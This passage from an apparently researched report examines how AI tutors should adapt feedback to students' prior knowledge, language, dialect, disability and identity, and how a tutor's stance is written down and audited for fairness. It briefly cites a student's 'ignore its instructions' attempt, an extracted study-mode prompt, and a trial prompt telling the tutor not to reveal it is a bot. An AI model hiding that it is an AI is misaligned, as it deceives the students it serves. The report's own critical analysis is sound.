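The usual explanation is that working memory can handle only a few pieces of information at a time. A beginner has to deal with each piece separately, so a step-by-step explanation saves effort. An advanced student has stored the pattern as a single unit, and checking the explanation against it takes extra effort. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018) describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and notes, while Shakespeare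 experts did better with the text alone. The experts couldn't help comparing the notes with their own interpretations.

Learning & the Brain reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from low-support teaching, by about 0.43. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities, so a developer should expect a smaller effect in letters to a principal than in algebra.

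Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, tested different kinds of practice on 155 computer science students learning to write logical proofs. All the students solved some problems on their own. Between those problems, one group read finished proofs, another used hints to fill in missing steps, and a third had to find and fix errors. The table shows how accurately they applied the rules of logic afterwards, with students split at the median score on an earlier test.

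| Practice between problems | Lower prior knowledge | Higher prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading finished proofs | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| Filling in steps with hints | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 71.1% | 82.6% |

Hints worked best for beginners and errors for advanced students, which is the crossover that learning styles lacked. There were only about 26 students in each cell, so the exact figures are rough. Giving an advanced student hints instead of errors loses about 3 points, while giving a beginner errors instead of hints loses between 7 and 8, so a tutor that isn't sure of a student's level should probably begin with hints.

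However, giving beginners more help does not always work. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* (2019) tested training in how to combine a text with its illustration. Only learners with enough prior knowledge benefited. The training was useless or even a hindrance to the others, perhaps because it gave them one more thing to learn. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (2026) cites conflicting results on worked examples, including a study of mathematical argumentation in which students with more prior knowledge gained more from them.

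The kind of help may matter more than the amount. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a language-model tutor on learners with low prior knowledge. When the tutor guided them through correcting their own mistakes, they resolved 64% of their errors. The other three conditions had very similar outcomes to one another, and the researchers suggest that beginners may learn as much from seeing the right answer as from an explanation of it.

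#### Adjusting help without a label

A label like "below standard" is a poor guide to any of this, because expertise is specific to a task. A student who fails spelling tests may argue brilliantly. Hou and colleagues built a tutor that adjusts its help to what the learner does. It divides a task into decisions, and for each decision the level of help follows a simple rule:

next level = 1 if the learner used the help

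next level = current level + 1 if the tutor gave help and the learner didn't use it

For the claim about grades in the eighth-grader's letter, the levels might be:

- Level 1: "What makes you think that students who do service get better grades?"
- Level 2: "Think of someone you know who does service. Has anything changed in how they do at school?"
- Level 3: "Compare 'Our team is good' with 'Our team won nine games out of ten.' What could you add to your sentence about grades?"
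- After that, the tutor suggests a piece of evidence the student could look for and moves on to the next claim, starting again at level 1.

A strong writer answers at level 1 and never sees the other levels. The tutor doesn't need to label either student, and both students' letters have to meet the same standard.

Hou and colleagues compared their adjusting tutor with one that only asked questions and one that did whatever the learner requested. 131 adults used each of the three on a Python programming task. The adjusting tutor frustrated people less than the question-only tutor did. It also gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, which was designed never to do so. Learners often ignored the tutor's questions, which makes it hard to tell whether help has worked. Reducing help was safe when the learner's message at least addressed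 the decision in question. The study mainly compared effort, delegation and frustration, not how much people learned.

Under this rule, the tutor also removes help once the student can manage without it. In a study that the Chartered College of Teaching describes, prompts helped psychology students write learning journals early in the semester. Later the prompts made no difference to their learning, and students who still had them were less motivated and put in less effort. Students whose prompts were gradually withdrawn as they improved did better than those who kept them throughout.

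### First language

A student who is still learning English has to understand a tutor's comment before learning anything from it. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment with 294 students in higher education. Those who studied material in a foreign language without language support learned less of both the subject and the language than those who studied it in their native language. In another study it cites, students whose dominant language was not English learned a programming concept better when taught in English and Tamil than in English alone. Both studies compared whole lessons, so the benefit for a two-sentence comment is probably smaller.

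This is enough to justify offering the explanation in Spanish, or defining a word such as "evidence" in Spanish within an English comment. The letter should still be in English if writing in English is part of the assignment. The tutor should also keep the question about grades, since nothing in this evidence suggests that comments on argument are less useful to English learners.

English-learner status alone is a poor basis for offering explanations in another language. It doesn't identify the student's home language, and some students can't read a language they speak. The tutor can ask every student whether they would like such explanations.

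The quality of help in a student's home language depends on how well the model knows that language. Roy and Roy examine Bengali, which has more than 240 million native speakers but makes up less than 0.5% of the web. They estimate that large English training collections hold about 67 times as much text as the Bengali part of a major collection of Indian languages. In the evaluations they cite, models did worse in Bengali than in English. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a developer should have Bengali-speaking teachers check the explanations before offering them, because a wrong explanation in Bengali could be worse than a clear one in simple English.

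### Dialect

Whether a tutor should correct dialect depends on the task, not on the student. In a mathematics answer, the tutor should comment on the mathematics. In a letter to a principal, it can give the standard form and explain that the reader will expect it, as in the earlier comment on "My brother be helping at the food bank". In a story or a quotation, it should leave the dialect alone.

In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) tested whether nonstandard English affects how GPT-4o scores math answers. They collected 394 real student answers with grammatical features of African American English, such as "I done it this way", and replaced one feature in each with its standard form. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 1.36 and the edited versions 1.39. The difference was not significant,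 and the study's margin of error makes an average penalty above about 0.13 points unlikely. But most of the edited answers still had other nonstandard features or spelling mistakes, so the comparison could have missed a penalty for nonstandard writing in general.

The researchers then told GPT-4o about the dialect and instructed it not to mark students down for it. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the edited versions, which the researchers take as a sign that such instructions help. But the new prompt also made the rubric easier, which could account for much of the rise. The top mark had previously required a "complete explanation or justification", and now an answer only had to be complete and correct.

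One of the edited answers shows how correcting dialect can change a student's meaning. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", apparently meaning that nobody could pay more than $12. The "standard" version reads "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which means the opposite. A tutor can make the same mistake as the trained researcher who edited this answer, so it should ask what a student means before rewriting a sentence it isn't sure of.

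Dialect can also affect the help a student gets. Jin and colleagues had seven models write essays from instructions in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners, and scored the essays. They report a significant difference in quality for only one model, Alpaca. By the paper's own threshold, though, six of the seven models had at least one significant difference, and the differences went in both directions. Rewriting the instructions also changed the content of some of them. One version in African American English omitted the request for specific reasons, which could affect the essay regardless of how the model responded to the dialect.

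In *Standard English, Black English, and Bidialectalism* (1989), Hanni Taylor compared two ways of teaching standard English to Black college students near Chicago. Students who studied the contrasts between Black English and standard English used about 59% fewer dialect features in their formal writing, while those who got conventional correction used slightly more than before. The study was small and old, but it favours explaining the difference over just correcting it. Some of the features, such as double negatives, are also common among White speakers in the American South, who should get the same explanation.

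### Disability

Special-education teachers distinguish accommodations from modifications. An accommodation changes how a student accesses the material or shows what they have learned, while a modification changes what the school expects them to learn. Reading the tutor's comments aloud to a student with dyslexia is an accommodation, but accepting the student's claim without evidence because of the dyslexia is a modification.

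The same tool can be an accommodation or a modification, depending on the goal. A spelling checker is an accommodation if the assignment is about persuading a principal, and a modification if it is about spelling. A tutor therefore can't apply a fixed list of accommodations without knowing the task's purpose.

When the prompt mentioned a learning disability, GPT-4o advised the student to split a sentence. The disability might have been a reason to make the advice more accessible, but it wasn't a reason to change the advice itself. Whether a sentence is too long for readers doesn't depend on the writer's diagnosis, so a tutor should give every student who wrote it the same advice about its length.

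The label is also broad. In American schools, "specific learning disability" covers difficulties with reading, writing and mathematics. Tan and colleagues' prompt mentioned only "a learning disability designation", which did not indicate whether the student had trouble with reading or writing. Simpler vocabulary does not help a student whose difficulty is with arithmetic. Students with dyslexia may also want different things, such as audio or short written comments.

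A tutor can handle much of this by asking every student whether they want comments read aloud, and whether they want them one at a time or all together. Students don't have to disclose a diagnosis to choose. If a student chooses one at a time, the tutor still has to deliver every comment, because dropping the harder ones would lower the standard. Where a school has agreed on specific accommodations, the tutor should provide them without making the student ask again, and the school may have a legal duty to make sure it does.

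### Motivation

Motivation is a poor label because it changes quickly. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built an AI writing coach for her classes, told Sparks in an interview that she would never use motivation to gauge writing proficiency, since it can shift with the task or topic. Instead, she gives the tool her rubric and a specific goal, such as getting a student who usually writes one to three sentences to work up to four or five.

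That aim passes the directness test because anyone can count sentences. Calling the student "unmotivated" is only a guess about why there are so few. A student who stops after three sentences may be bored, tired or stuck, or may think the letter is finished. These call for different responses, so the tutor can ask, "Are you stuck, or is this everything you want to say?"

If the student is stuck or bored, the tutor might offer a choice between working on the claim about grades and adding a new reason. That is a reasonable change of method, but the tutor shouldn't replace the question about evidence with "I love this example!" When the session ends, the tutor should also discard whatever it learned about the student's mood, so that a bad day in October doesn't affect its comments in May.

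### Race, gender and income

Almost no use of a student's race passes the tests. For every use that might seem to pass, the tutor has a better option. It can ask about home language, look at the dialect in the student's writing, or do something that works for every student, such as giving wise feedback or using examples from several cultures.

A tutor has one small legitimate use for a student's gender. In Spanish, "Are you sure?" is "¿Estás segura?" to a girl and "¿Estás seguro?" to a boy, so a tutor that writes in Spanish may need to know how the student wants to be addressed. Only the word ending should change. In English, the tutor can address any student as "you".

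Family income can limit which advice a student can follow. Telling a student to visit a museum or subscribe to a newspaper is unhelpful if they can't afford it. But a tutor can suggest free sources to everyone and ask what each student has access to, which also helps a well-off student who lives fifty miles from a museum. Income is no reason to simplify an explanation, because a tutor can usually tell from a student's answer if they didn't understand it.

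Apart from forms of address, then, what remains is content the student has chosen to bring up.

### The letter, attribute by attribute

The table applies the tests to the longer version of the eighth-grader's letter:

> i think everyone should have to do community service. Students who do it get better grades. I translate for my grandmother at the clinic and it taught me to be patient.

The tutor should ask an unlabelled student about the evidence for better grades, comment on the capital "I", and respond to the clinic example with a question such as "How could service teach other students patience too?" Each row shows the comment that the tutor is most likely to drop because of the label, but the tutor should keep the others too.

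| Attribute known | Comment that should stay fixed | Permitted change | Forbidden inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier essays left claims unsupported | The question about grades | Smaller steps if the student doesn't answer | This student can only handle spelling corrections |
| Earlier essays argued well | The note on the capital "I" | A further challenge: did the volunteers have better grades to begin with? | A strong writer has no basic errors |
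| English learner who speaks Spanish | The question about grades | An explanation in Spanish, or a comparison of "I" with "yo" | Weak English means weak reasoning |
| Speaks African American English | The question about grades | None here, because the dialect doesn't appear in the letter | The student needs extra grammar |
| Dyslexia | The question about grades | Comments read aloud or one at a time | The argument should be simpler |
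| Stopped after three sentences today | The question about grades | A choice of which part to develop first | The student won't revise |
| Hispanic | The question about the clinic | None | The letter should say more about family duties |
| Female | The question about grades | Word endings, if the comment is in Spanish | The student would rather write about feelings |
| Low family income | The question about grades | None | The student has a small vocabulary |

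The further challenge for the strong writer is an extension, though it may look like a higher standard. The tutor should offer it to any student who has supported the claim about grades.

### Hard cases

#### A student who writes about their own identity

A student might add to the letter: "I'm one of four Black students in my grade, and the litter clean-up was the first time I talked to most of the others." Ignoring the student's race here would mean ignoring the evidence. The tutor could write:

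> This shows that service can bring together people who don't usually talk. Would it have worked as well if the school had made everyone come?

The comment takes the experience seriously and tests it against the argument for compulsory service. A tutor that wrote only "powerful!" would not help the student, and one that suggested a paragraph on systemic racism would be choosing the subject for the student.

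A tutor should apply the same rule about personal evidence to every student. It can check this by replacing the student's identity with another fact that plays the same role in the argument. If the student had written "I'm new at this school, and the litter clean-up was the first time I talked to most of the others", the tutor should ask the same question. The models that Tan and colleagues tested would probably fail this check. GPT-3.5-turbo told a writer labelled White to avoid the first person and concentrate on facts, while writers labelled Black were encouraged to say more about their experiences.

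Some disclosures need more than a comment on the student's argument. If a student describes racist abuse at school, the tutor should acknowledge the abuse and point the student to an adult who can help. It should do the same for a student of any race who describes being bullied.

#### A student who asks for culturally specific help

Suppose a student asks for an explanation of percentages that uses the money children get at Eid, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The request settles the refusal test, and the tutor doesn't need to infer anything. The request doesn't show that the student will learn more this way, just as people's requests for lessons in their learning style didn't show that those lessons would teach them more. But Eid money works as well as any other money for teaching percentages, and when examples are equally good, the tutor should use the one the student prefers.

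The tutor should apply the request only to this task and not assume the student wants Eid in every lesson. If a student asks only for an example "from my culture", the tutor should ask which culture, because models readily use stereotypes when the culture isn't specified.

A student's request is a weaker reason to change the teaching when the change would affect the lesson's goal. A student who says "I'm a visual learner, so only use diagrams" can have a diagram wherever one suits the material, but still has to read the text if the lesson is about reading. A student who asks to skip the question about evidence because of a disability needs another way to work on it.

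#### Two attributes that call for opposite changes

Many conflicts disappear when the tutor applies each change only to the relevant part of its comment. A student who won debating contests in Mexico and moved to Texas last year needs more help with English and less with argument. The tutor can write the grammar note in Spanish and ask the hardest version of the question about grades, whereas a single setting for "level" would get one of these wrong.

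Liu and colleagues describe two invented students. Alex writes well but freezes on multi-step maths problems, while Blake is quick at maths but reads slowly. Their tutor explained the same word problem to Alex through a story and to Blake through equations. This is fair to Blake if the lesson is about solving equations, because skipping the story removes an obstacle, but if the lesson is about turning a story into an equation, the tutor has done the part that Blake most needed to practise. Blake's profile also says that confidence grows when learning feels "active and visual", which is very close to a learning style.

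Other conflicts are real, such as when a student with dyslexia is also learning English. The student may want as little text as possible because of the dyslexia, but may need extra text to explain a rule in English. The tutor could give one short sentence and let the student open a longer explanation or listen to it in Spanish. This seems sensible, but the student might never open the explanation. Tan and colleagues also tested each label separately, so we can't predict from their results what a model would write when given both.

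## How can a tutor's way of teaching be written down?

A developer who has decided what a tutor may do differently for each student must then choose where to write that decision. It can go into the company's general rules for the model, the product's system prompt or a teacher's own settings. Training examples also shape a tutor, as do the rubrics people use to score its replies. Different people control these, and a rule that works in one place may be too vague or too weak in another.

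### The company's general rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

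OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also ranks instructions. Some of its rules bind everyone, while others are defaults that developers or users can override. If a developer and a user disagree, the developer's instruction normally takes precedence. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrated this with a maths tutor whose developer had ruled out full solutions. When a ninth-grader tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should still give only a hint.

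OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public rules let people see why a model treats them as it does and object if the treatment seems unfair. The October edition of the Model Spec added a section on memory and other context, which the German technology site KIberblick summarised in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). One sentence reads, "It should not use or mention context merely because it is available." The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and give full and correct answers to questions about how it used context. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So if a developer has told the tutor to ask about evidence, it should do so even if it guesses that the student would rather have praise.

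Anthropic's constitution includes fair and equal treatment among the many values Claude should weigh, and it doesn't allow a business to use Claude to discriminate illegally against the business's own users. But neither company's rules would reliably prevent a comment that corrects the "i" in the eighth-grader's letter and leaves out the question about grades. That comment is probably legal, and a model could produce it by treating English-learner status as relevant context. General rules have to suit programmers and novelists as well as students, so they can't rank evidence above spelling.

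These defaults also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on 18 August, ten weeks before the October one. The October edition dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, so a tutor's tone could change after an update even if its developer had not touched the system prompt. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer should therefore write down anything a lesson depends on rather than rely on the company's defaults.

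### Training a model to follow a stated pedagogy

Google's LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching, is the best-documented attempt to make a model teach in a specified way. Its developers hoped to draw on general principles of good teaching but found few that were universal. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, point out that most research on learning uses small groups of similar people, usually in Western countries and often in a single subject, so its results are hard to generalise.

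Schools and education companies gave Google a second reason not to commit to one pedagogy. *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, 2024) reports that the right behaviour for an AI tutor varies so much with age, subject, language and culture that good practice in one setting can contradict good practice in another. Developers most wanted a model that followed their instructions even when a student tried to get round them. Training a separate model for each product would cost too much, and the next general model would soon make each one obsolete.

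The team's answer was "pedagogical instruction following". It has two stages:

1. The model learns from example conversations. Each begins with a different system instruction describing how the tutor in that conversation teaches.
2. People judge the model's replies by how closely they follow the instruction. Their judgements train a reward model, which then scores new replies during reinforcement learning.

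The second stage helped much more than the first because the judgements captured fine distinctions in how to interpret an instruction over a long conversation.

The instructions in the first stage must be specific. Suppose two example conversations both begin with "You are a helpful tutor", but one tutor asks questions and the other explains everything. The instruction doesn't help the model predict what either tutor will write next, so the model learns to ignore it. If the first conversation instead begins with "Ask one question at a time and don't give the answer" and the second with "Explain the rule, then set an exercise", the instructions help with prediction and the model can learn to use them.

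The same reasoning suggests that a tutor could learn a stance nobody wrote down. If the tutors in the examples praised girls more than boys and the instructions never mentioned gender, the model could learn to do the same. The method would also make a tutor follow a bad instruction more reliably, such as "English learners mainly need help with spelling." Training a tutor with rewards for good teaching does not prevent such problems either, since it widened the first-language gap in TutorRL-7B.

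#### The rubric brings back some of the choice

The LearnLM team had experienced tutors play students in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the conversations. On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to GPT-4o by 31%. LearnLM was adapted from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the 13% is the best measure of what the training added. The tutors who had played the students showed no clear preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models date from 2024.

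The experts also scored each tutor on a rubric covering cognitive load, active learning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), curiosity, and how well the tutor adapted to the learner. The rubric reflects a particular view of good teaching, although its aims are sensible and the LearnLM Team considers its core principles widely accepted. If a teacher told the tutor to explain everything to beginners before asking any questions, a tutor that obeyed might lose marks for active learning. A company that trained a tutor on those marks would favour its own pedagogy over the teacher's.

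The rubric also applies to one conversation at a time, so a tutor could get the same high score with a boy and a girl even if it asked the boy for evidence and the girl for feelings.

### The trial in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in the United Kingdom. The students were using Eedi, a maths platform with short units of multiple-choice questions. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of the 165 students received a hint pre-written by Eedi. The other 74 entered a chat, and the software chose at random each time between a human tutor and LearnLM. Each message LearnLM drafted went to one of 17 human tutors, who checked it before the student saw it.

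| Students who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning because it concerns a new problem on the next topic. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there is 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The supervisors approved 76.4% of its drafts unchanged or with a tiny change, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. These are good results for a supervised tutor, but the trial did not test LearnLM on its own.

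The trial shows very little about equal treatment because its main results are averages over all students, which can hide opposite effects. If LearnLM had raised success by 8 points for 90% of students and lowered it by 17 points for the other 10%, the average gain would still be 5.5 points. At the five schools, 2% to 11% of students spoke English as an additional language. If the 74 students in the chat group were typical of their schools, only about one to eight of them did, which is too few for a useful comparison.

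Human supervision also makes bias harder to detect. About a fifth of the supervisors' edits changed the tone or persona of a message. A supervisor might have removed a patronising remark before the student saw it, or added one. To find out whether LearnLM itself treats students differently, a researcher would have to test its unedited drafts with counterfactual pairs.

#### What the prompt left open

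The researchers published the full system prompt, so readers can compare a tutor's written stance with what teachers thought of the results, which is rarely possible. It instructed LearnLM to be "clipped" and Socratic (teaching by asking questions), and to address the student's specific misconception without giving the answer. The prompt also contained the student's first name, so LearnLM had a proxy for gender and ethnicity.

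The software added one instruction for the student's year group and another for the score it predicted on the quiz. The instruction for Year 10 students was to "explore complex topics in depth, using nuanced language", and the one for students with a predicted score below 50% was to "use brief, simple language". A struggling Year 10 student would trigger both, and the prompt had no rule for choosing between them. The second instruction also treats a low maths score as a sign of weak reading, although many students who struggle with equations read well.

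Another ambiguity in the prompt may have caused many of the supervisors' edits. If a student already knew the answer, LearnLM could send them back to the lesson "or" it could "dig deeper", but the prompt did not specify when to do which. The most common reason for an edit was the pace of the conversation (44.3%), and all five tutors interviewed raised it. One described LearnLM asking for an explanation while the student wanted to know, "Can I go now?" The prompt did tell LearnLM to let students go when they asked, so the model may be partly at fault.

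The prompt also included an instruction not to let students know that the tutor was a bot. The students had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI, and a person approved every message. But without a human supervisor, one of the prompt's sample replies to rude students, "you are speaking to a real person!", would be false.

### Study modes and their instructions

In 2025, OpenAI released study mode in ChatGPT, Google released Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic released learning mode in Claude. All three guide students with questions instead of simply answering. Google has also built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini itself.

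What the public can read depends on the company and the level. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public, but they apply to every use of the models and don't rank priorities for comments on an essay. For study mode, the public has the text that Willison extracted in July 2025, but OpenAI can change such text at any time. Google published the prompt from the British trial, but Eedi's software assembled that prompt for maths questions, so it doesn't show how Guided Learning would treat a letter to a principal. A school that wants to know a tutor's written stance should ask the company for the current system prompt, with its date, and for notice of any changes.

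Even a published prompt leaves out whatever the model learned in training. Two products with the same instructions but different models could comment on the letter quite differently.

### A specification for the letter

Here is a short system prompt for the assignment on community service, with the ambiguity that each clause removes.

| Part | Clause | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
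| Aim | Help the student make this letter more likely to persuade the principal. Don't write sentences for the student to copy. | "Improve the letter" could mean correcting it or rewriting it. |
| Priorities | First, ask about the claim that most needs evidence. Next, ask how any personal example supports the argument. Then point out one language error. | "Comment on content and grammar" allows six notes on grammar and one vague remark about content. |
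| Tone | Be friendly and direct. Praise only what you can point to in the letter, and never instead of asking for evidence. | "Be encouraging" allows "Great start!" to replace criticism. |
| Facts you may use | The student's work on this assignment; the language, format and form of address the student has chosen; and any support the school has agreed to provide. | "Personalise your feedback" leaves the model to decide which parts of the record matter. |
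| Permitted changes | Use smaller steps if the student doesn't answer. Explain in the language the student has chosen. Give comments aloud or one at a time if the student prefers. Never drop a comment because of these changes. | "Adapt to English learners" could mean explaining in Spanish or expecting less. |
| Forbidden inferences | Don't guess ability, interests or family life from a name, dialect, language or disability. Don't suggest culture or family as a topic unless the student has raised it. | The tutor could ask for evidence and then recommend "family responsibilities" as the evidence. |
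| Disclosure | Tell the student that you are an AI. If a comment depends on a setting or a school record, name it and explain how to change it. | The student can't tell a comment that everyone gets from one that depends on a profile. |

The prompts in *Marked Pedagogies* didn't specify what a student needed, and the models often gave English learners feedback on spelling. Under the specification, the tutor still starts with the question about grades when a student has chosen explanations in Spanish. It then asks how service could teach other students patience, and finally compares the English "I" with the Spanish "yo".

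Some of these clauses are much easier to enforce than others. The LearnLM Team distinguishes hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", from soft ones, such as "use a motivating tone". The order of the comments and the limit of one language error are hard constraints, and anyone can see whether a reply meets them. "Friendly and direct" is a soft constraint, and people will disagree about whether a reply meets it. It makes sense to protect the most important comment, the question about evidence, with a hard constraint, so that the student receives it even if people disagree about the tone.

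The developer shouldn't rely on the model to obey the clause about facts, because instructions to ignore details such as race and family income have worked poorly. It is safer for the software to leave those details, and everything else that isn't on the list, out of the prompt. The clause on forbidden inferences is the weakest because the sentence about the grandmother and the clinic is in the letter, so the developer can only write the instruction and check whether it works.

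The tutor also still has to use judgement. The letter doesn't support its claims that students who do service get better grades and that everyone should have to do it, and a tutor could reasonably ask about either first. The developer can settle this with a worked example, but it should be a hard one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. A letter with one unsupported claim and one small error would have the same fault. A better example would be a letter with twelve language errors and one unsupported claim, from a student who has asked for explanations in Spanish. In the sample reply, the tutor would ask about the claim and then mention one of the errors.

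### Whose pedagogy should it be?

That example is also the one people are most likely to disagree about. A teacher might be happy to leave eleven of the twelve errors for another day, while a parent who has lost jobs because of imperfect English might want the tutor to correct them all.

LearnLM's designers would leave such decisions to the developer or teacher. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, looked at how much work this leaves for teachers. They interviewed 30 schoolteachers who often used tools like ChatGPT, ten each from South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They call the gap between a model's defaults and what a teacher needs locally "cultural distance", and they count the curriculum, the languages of the classroom and the teacher's own philosophy as part of culture. They sort the gaps by how much effort a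 teacher needs to close them:

- Low: a few small edits are enough, as with a message to parents.
- Middle: the teacher has to keep prompting and rewriting, for example because test questions are at the wrong level or a local tradition gets only a vague mention.
- High: no effort by the teacher is enough, because the model doesn't support the language, the knowledge has never been put online, or the company's filters block the topic.

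The high level is the main problem with simply leaving pedagogy to teachers. A teacher can write "explain in the student's home language" in the settings, but if the model barely knows that language, only the company can fix the problem. The middle level may be unfair to some teachers, because those whose classrooms differ most from the defaults have to do the most unpaid work to get a usable tutor.

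The study can't show how common each level is, because Xiao and colleagues chose three very different places to develop the concept and interviewed only frequent users. Teachers who had given up on the tools might have described larger gaps. The teachers were also mostly preparing their own lessons and materials, whereas a student alone with a tutor has no teacher to rewrite a bad default before the student reads it.

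Companies, school systems, teachers and families each have a good claim to write the specification, but each also has a weakness. A company can test a rule on thousands of letters before any student sees it, but it knows nothing about the class. A school system sets the curriculum and, where it is public, answers to voters, though most voters may care little about a small group's language. Teachers know the students and the assignment, but they can also be biased. When researchers instructed some teachers to communicate high standards, negative remarks about ability became more common. Families know things about a child that no record contains, but parents sometimes want something different from what the child wants.

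Amy Gutmann's *Democratic Education* (1987) argues that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over schooling, but that none of them may use it to suppress rational inquiry or exclude any child from an adequate education. Gutmann does not list software companies among those who share this authority. Their strongest claim is probably to enforce limits like these rather than to choose the pedagogy.

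Four parties could each decide part of the specification. The company would guarantee the disclosure and the ban on inferences from identity, and prevent the other parties from switching them off. The school system would set the standard for persuasive letters and decide which records the tutor may use. The teacher would set the aim and the order of priorities for each assignment. Students and their families would choose the language and format of the help.

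They could also ask for more help than the teacher had planned, as long as the tutor kept the original comments. For example, the parent could have the tutor correct all twelve errors after it asked about the unsupported claim. If the parent wanted to drop the question about evidence to make room for grammar, the tutor would follow the teacher's instruction and keep the question, because the assignment is meant to teach the use of evidence.

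The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, but it has no separate rank for a school, a teacher or a parent, so the product's developer has to build those ranks. If the software puts the teacher's rules in the system prompt, they should outrank a student's request to drop the question about evidence. If it adds them as an ordinary user message, they have the same rank as the student's words, and the student may be able to cancel them with one sentence.

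## How can the written stance be tested and audited?

An auditor can test a written stance by giving the tutor the same letter many times, changing one detail about the student, and counting how often the replies break each clause. The auditor must first decide which differences in how the tutor treats students are faults.

### What counts as a failure?

Zhao and colleagues record a "fairness violation" whenever the 95% confidence interval for a gap between two groups excludes zero. This test counts any reliable difference in teaching as a fault, which is right only if the tutor should be identity-blind. An audit against a specification has to check both that the tutor still gives every student what all students should get and that it makes the changes in the specification.

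Suppose the eighth-grader has asked for explanations in Spanish. The two kinds of audit could judge the same replies differently:

| What the tutor does when the student chooses Spanish | Any difference is a fault | Audit against the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the same comments, all in English | Pass | Fail, because it ignores the student's choice |
| Asks about the grades and explains the capital "I" in Spanish | Fail | Pass |
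| Explains the capital "I" in Spanish and leaves out the question about grades | Fail | Fail |

An audit against a specification can also pass a bad tutor if the specification is bad. A tutor that followed the clause "English learners mainly need help with spelling" would pass, so someone has to review the clauses before testing whether the tutor follows them.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that the right fairness outcome for a model with many uses depends on the context. It therefore sets no single outcome, such as a rule that groups' selection rates stay within 80% of each other, and instead recommends disclosing how a system was built and evaluating it under different designs and inputs. A tutor for one assignment has a known context, so a school can also set the fairness outcomes in advance.

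Companies already test models against their own rules. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI used its Model Spec to build a measurable test of political bias and ran it on 500 prompts. A developer could build a similar test of a tutor from a teaching specification.

### Turning clauses into counts

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes how to audit a chatbot without access to its inner workings. The auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic messages, rewrites them to vary one feature, collects the replies and compares their quality. The standard for quality depends on the product, since refusing to answer a direct question is usually a fault in a shopping assistant but may be good teaching in a tutor. Harvey and colleagues suggest looking for the standard in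 the owner's statements, such as Khan Academy's aim that Khanmigo should "guide learners to find the answer themselves".

A specification provides more of these standards. The table shows how an auditor might test some of the clauses for the letter, using invented limits.

| Clause | What the auditor counts | What differs between the prompts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the claim that most needs evidence | Replies that comment on the argument | English-learner label or none | A drop of at most 5 percentage points |
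| Explain in the language the student has chosen | Replies with explanations in Spanish | Language setting | At least 95% with the Spanish setting, at most 1% without it |
| Never praise instead of asking for evidence | Replies with praise and no question about evidence | "Black" or "White" | A gap of at most 3 points |
| Don't suggest family or culture as a topic unless the student has raised it | Replies that suggest either one | The student's name | At most 1% for any name |

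The auditor should set these limits before seeing any replies, to avoid the temptation to choose limits that the tutor happens to meet. "Be friendly and direct" is not in the table because teachers would first have to agree on examples of replies that break it.

The auditor should also test the finished product, not just the model inside it. Khanmigo, for example, uses a calculator for arithmetic, so the model alone might make mistakes that students never see.

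#### Building the pairs

Writing the same letter in two dialects is harder than adding a label to a prompt. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in African American English that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers were also told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and some removed swear words without being asked. A search for common swear words found more of them in the original than in the rewritten version over 10% of the time. A model that reacted only to swearing could therefore appear to react to dialect.

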